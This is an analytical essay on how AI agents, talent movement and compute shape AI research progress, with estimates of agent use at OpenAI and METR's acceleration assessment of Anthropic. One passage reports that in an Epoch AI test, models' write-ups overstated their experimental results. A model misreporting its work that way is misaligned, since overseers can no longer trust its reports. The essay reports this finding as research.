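Chinese developers have also invented their own methods. Epoch AI mentions two from DeepSeek: MLA, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs for earlier tokens, and GRPO, a simpler form of reinforcement learning. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, also cites Alibaba's and Moonshot's work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Scarce compute gives these companies a strong reason to look for such savings. They may also be more willing to try risky designs, because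 a failed run costs them less than it would a company with a far larger cluster.

Most Chinese developers publish their models' parameters and code. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, argues that this openness lets them innovate close to the frontier despite their limited compute, because each company can build on what the others have tested instead of repeating their experiments. But American developers can read the same papers, so a published improvement makes developers in both countries more efficient and does little to close the gap between them.

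Ideas also spread from companies that publish very little. Once competitors know that something is possible, they know which line of research is worth funding. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. These cheaper copies do not show that the followers were better researchers, because the original developers had to pay for finding the method as well as for the final training run.

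### What people take with them when they leave

Papers leave out much of what it takes to train a good model. 华尔街见闻 reports that Chinese researchers call this knowledge the "recipe": how large to make the model, how to mix the data, what order to train in, and which small tricks matter. Much of it comes from failed experiments, and one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more.

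In one of the article's examples, Zhou Chang, who had worked on pretraining multimodal models at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 and helped it make rapid progress on models that handle images and video. That work became the basis of its successful video model Seedance. In another, a core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 moved to Moonshot and is listed as an author on the Kimi K3 report. He worked mainly on training the model to write software as an agent, which was Z.ai's strength. These accounts come partly from industry insiders, and neither product would have depended on one person alone.

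The knowledge can spread before anyone changes jobs, because some candidates explain their current team's methods in interviews with competitors. According to the article, interviews are the most frequent source of leaked technical details. Hiring also carries the knowledge across borders. Wu Yonghui, a former research vice-president at Google DeepMind who worked on Gemini, leads ByteDance's model group, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI.

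Secrets do not last long because the people who know them change jobs. Suppose 30 people know how a new method works, and each has a 10% chance per year of leaving for a competitor. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves within six months is 79%. With ten people, it is 41%. A company can therefore keep a secret longer by telling fewer of its staff, but then fewer of them can use it or improve on it.

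An employee who leaves for a competitor may know only part of the recipe for training a model, and the new employer still has to adapt it and train a model. Staff also move to the companies that are already ahead, so the leaders learn from the followers too. But each move makes it harder to keep a lead that depends only on knowledge. Meta's expensive hiring in 2025 was partly an attempt to acquire its competitors' knowledge.

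If a researcher's discovery reaches every major developer within a year, it improves all their models and soon stops explaining why one company's model is better than another's. Chips do not spread this way, so compute can explain most of the ranking of companies even if researchers are responsible for a large part of everyone's progress.

A ByteDance employee told 36Kr, the Chinese technology publication behind the 华尔街见闻 article, that the company keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the whole of the other. This protects ByteDance's ability to do the work, but it also doubles the number of people who could take the recipe elsewhere.

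## How AI agents substitute for human researchers

Until recently, a company could get more research labour only by hiring people. It can now also run AI agents that write code, launch experiments and analyse the results. The amount of research labour available to a company therefore depends partly on how many chips it has, which changes the question of whether talent or compute is scarcer.

### Compute that works as labour

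With agents, research labour becomes

L = H + A × K/c

H is the number of human researchers and K is inference compute. The constant c is the compute that one agent needs to do a researcher's work using today's methods. A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 today. As A rises, the same chips can run more agents. In the research production function, K stood for experimental compute, which is called E here.

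Chips that run agents cannot run experiments at the same time. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 research chips, labour and experiments have equal weight, and σ (how easily one can replace the other) is 1. The table shows the best way to divide the chips between agents and experiments as each agent needs fewer chips to run.

| Chips per agent (c/A) | Chips running agents | Agents | Total labour | Research effort |
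|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 49,000 | 24,500 | 25,500 | 3.61 |

If each agent needs 100 chips, the company gains nothing by moving 1% of its chips from experiments to agents. Taking those 1,000 chips away from experiments lowers effort by 0.5%, and the ten agents they run add 1% to labour, which raises effort by the same 0.5%. If each agent needs two chips, almost half the chips run agents, and people supply only 4% of the labour. Labour increases 25-fold, but effort rises only 3.6-fold, partly because fewer chips are left for experiments. If σ were 0.5, the company would do best to use only about a tenth of its chips for agents, and effort would rise 1.6-fold.

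OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote this statement, found no public data on how large that share is at any company.

Chips also move quickly between uses. In August 2026, new security restrictions at OpenAI cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them, although the experiments that replaced the Astra work were presumably less valuable.

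A serious flaw in the formula for L is that it implies enough weak agents can replace any researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than he does.

The paper instead divides research into tasks, of which AI can do a share α. People must do the rest. Even with unlimited agents, research capacity cannot exceed

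H × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and its value is 0.61. If agents can do half of the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, and research capacity can rise to at most 5.9 times what the staff could do alone. If agents can do 80% of the tasks, the limit is about 62 times. More chips can increase capacity only up to this limit, and raising the limit requires agents that can do new kinds of work.

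### How much agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its own use of agents, in reports from September and November 2026. The August figures below come from the September report. The others come from the November report, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 (October) |
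| Median use per researcher per day, at list prices | over $600 (August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. Median use quadrupled between mid-August and October, which fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In August, the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth of agents a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top figure at $23,000.

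Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 per agent workday. Anthropic's average staff cost of $1.3 million a year is about $5,200 per working day, or twelve times as much. The comparison is rough because it sets a median at one company against an average at another, and because OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models. It also doesn't show how much an agent workday is worth, since an agent may spend eight hours on the wrong approach.

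OpenAI also found that researchers who run experiments each ran more of them in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Agents are one possible reason, but OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over that period.

### How useful the work is

Agents that fail more than half the time can still save labour. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result would take half an hour. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves almost an hour on average, as long as the check catches every failure. If explaining and checking take an hour and a half, delegating takes more time on average than it saves.

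Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs trained models. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and OpenAI accepts that this may explain part of the improvement. For example, if these were the only two kinds of task and their success rates stayed the same, increasing the share of checks on training runs from 10% to 40% would raise the average success rate from 30% to 47%.

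People still have to help with longer tasks. In the September report, over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

A survey in the November report gives a more direct estimate of the value of agents. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to headcount, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, so agents make each person 1.67 times as productive. That is far less than one would expect from the number of agent workdays. But the question was hypothetical, and losing 40% of a team harms it in ways that have little to do with that quarter's output.

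### Skills that remain scarce

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This is weak evidence that agents plan badly, because a plan may be much shorter than the code that carries it out. But researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

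Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could do a whole research project. The models had to invent a training method that matched the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that method, but the models had never seen it. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

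Epoch AI's test is harder than it looks because it compared the models with a human idea that had already succeeded. Most human ideas fail, and a typical research team with the same budget might also have found little. The models' exaggerated write-ups are still a problem for any company that wants to run thousands of agents, because someone has to check which results are real.

Models do better at individual decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison at Anthropic of research decisions made by staff and by Claude. Models released in 2025 beat the human decision 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. On this measure, Claude already has better research taste than the staff it was compared with. But a company also needs people to notice which decisions matter and to pursue one direction for months, and a win rate on separate decisions is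 only weak evidence of either skill.

Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

Checking results may become the scarcest skill if agents produce them much faster than people can review them. For example, OpenAI released mathematical results in October 2026, and The Rundown AI reports that it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Reviewers can find an error in a proof by reading it, but finding one in a claimed training improvement may take another expensive training run.

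In the November interviews, OpenAI's researchers said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### When progress would sustain its own acceleration

Better models make research more productive, which in turn leads to better models. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

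Suppose a model improves by one point, and each point raises research effort by x%. The calculation has three steps:

- Research effort rises by x%.
- Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by x% as well. Cunningham and colleagues use Ho and colleagues' threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency and assume that research effort also triples each year, which gives a return to research of 1.
- Each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. This comes from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect.

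The original point therefore leads to another 0.065 × x points. If x is above about 15, each point leads to more than one further point, and progress accelerates by itself. If x is lower, each round of gains is smaller than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate x by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI did not speed engineers up at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This is below the threshold, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

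Feedback of this strength would still more than double the effect of any other improvement, without ever becoming self-sustaining. At 9%, one point of progress leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.3 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points.

### How far to trust the 15% and the 9%

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. The fourfold gain comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the possibility that the survey mostly captured "vibes". The gain also applies to engineers' work, which is only part of research effort. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight, making labour four times as productive only doubles research effort, and x falls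 to about 4%.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. Early coding agents helped little, so most of the gain may have come from the last few points. Cunningham and colleagues expect x to keep rising for this reason.

The 15% threshold depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, while the estimate of algorithmic progress varies.

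| Algorithmic gain per year | Source | Rise in effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 42% |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 18% |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 15% |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 7% |

Using Epoch AI's estimate, 9% would already be enough, but it would be far too little using the small-scale estimate. There is a case for using the small-scale estimate, because the condition is about progress with a fixed amount of compute.

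*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion with its model of research tasks. In the model, acceleration continues only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough and each chip does more and more research work. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations overall, 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

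Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating x from spending. Under the cost-share argument, if running agents takes 20% of research spending, 1% more agents raises research effort by 0.2%. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one index point has roughly the same effect as 15–30% more agents. On those figures, x would reach 15% only if agents accounted for between half and all of research spending.

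OpenAI was probably well short of that in October. If it had 2,000 researchers who each used an average of $5,000 a day at list prices, the total would be about $3.7 billion a year. That is about 15% of its R&D compute, assuming half of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to R&D. But if use doubled every month, that share would reach half in less than two months, so the estimate could soon be out of date. Growth would also have to slow around then, because agents would be using a large share of the chips that experiments need.

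### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI had sped up development at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

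METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

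METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they were confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The assessment also had no control group, and it covers well-specified tasks, on which AI may improve faster than on research with vague goals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities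 are getting harder to measure.

In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

### Does a doubling contradict the calibration?

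AI progress can double in speed even if the feedback is too weak for progress to sustain itself. Let s be the number of further points that each point of progress leads to. If staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times its old speed. A speed-up of 1.9 needs s = 0.47, which corresponds to an x of about 7%. METR's whole confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, corresponds to an x of 5–10%. All of these values are below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 9% would predict a speed-up of about 2.3.

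This calculation assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025 and that progress has settled at its new speed. The second assumption is doubtful, because if feedback were above the threshold, progress would also double in speed before accelerating further, and one year of data is not enough to tell the two cases apart. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers it reasonable to assume by default that the speed-up will keep growing as models improve. She thinks a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

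Cotra also estimates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become to explain the overall speed-up in progress. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than overall progress, perhaps two- to threefold after allowing for uncertainty. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally to algorithmic progress, labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so she raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

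A tenfold gain in this sense is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

Even a twelvefold gain in labour productivity seems too small to make progress 1.9 times as fast, if the calibration is right. Algorithms usually improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. At 1.9 times that speed, it would grow about 170-fold a year (15^1.9). Training compute would still provide a factor of 5, so algorithms would have to provide a factor of 34. With a return to research of 1, research effort would also have to grow 34-fold a year. But making labour twelve times as productive raises research effort only about 3.5-fold if labour and experimental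 compute have equal weight.

Cotra's requirement is lower mainly because she makes only a modest allowance for ideas getting harder to find over several months. The gap could also mean that research yields more progress than the calibration assumes, in which case the threshold is below 15% and Anthropic may be close to it. The acceleration may also be smaller than 1.9. With METR's estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models, algorithms would need to improve about ninefold a year, which is much easier to reconcile with what staff report. Agents might also choose and design experiments better, so that each chip used for experiments produces more. A calculation based on labour alone leaves out this effect.

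The most useful number would be x for the latest models rather than an average since early 2025. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in the spring and a twelvefold gain by the autumn. If both figures were accurate and applied to all research effort, x would be above the threshold as long as that tripling came from an improvement of seven index points or fewer. If labour is only half of research effort, the limit would be three points. Anthropic could do this calculation because it knows how its internal models score.
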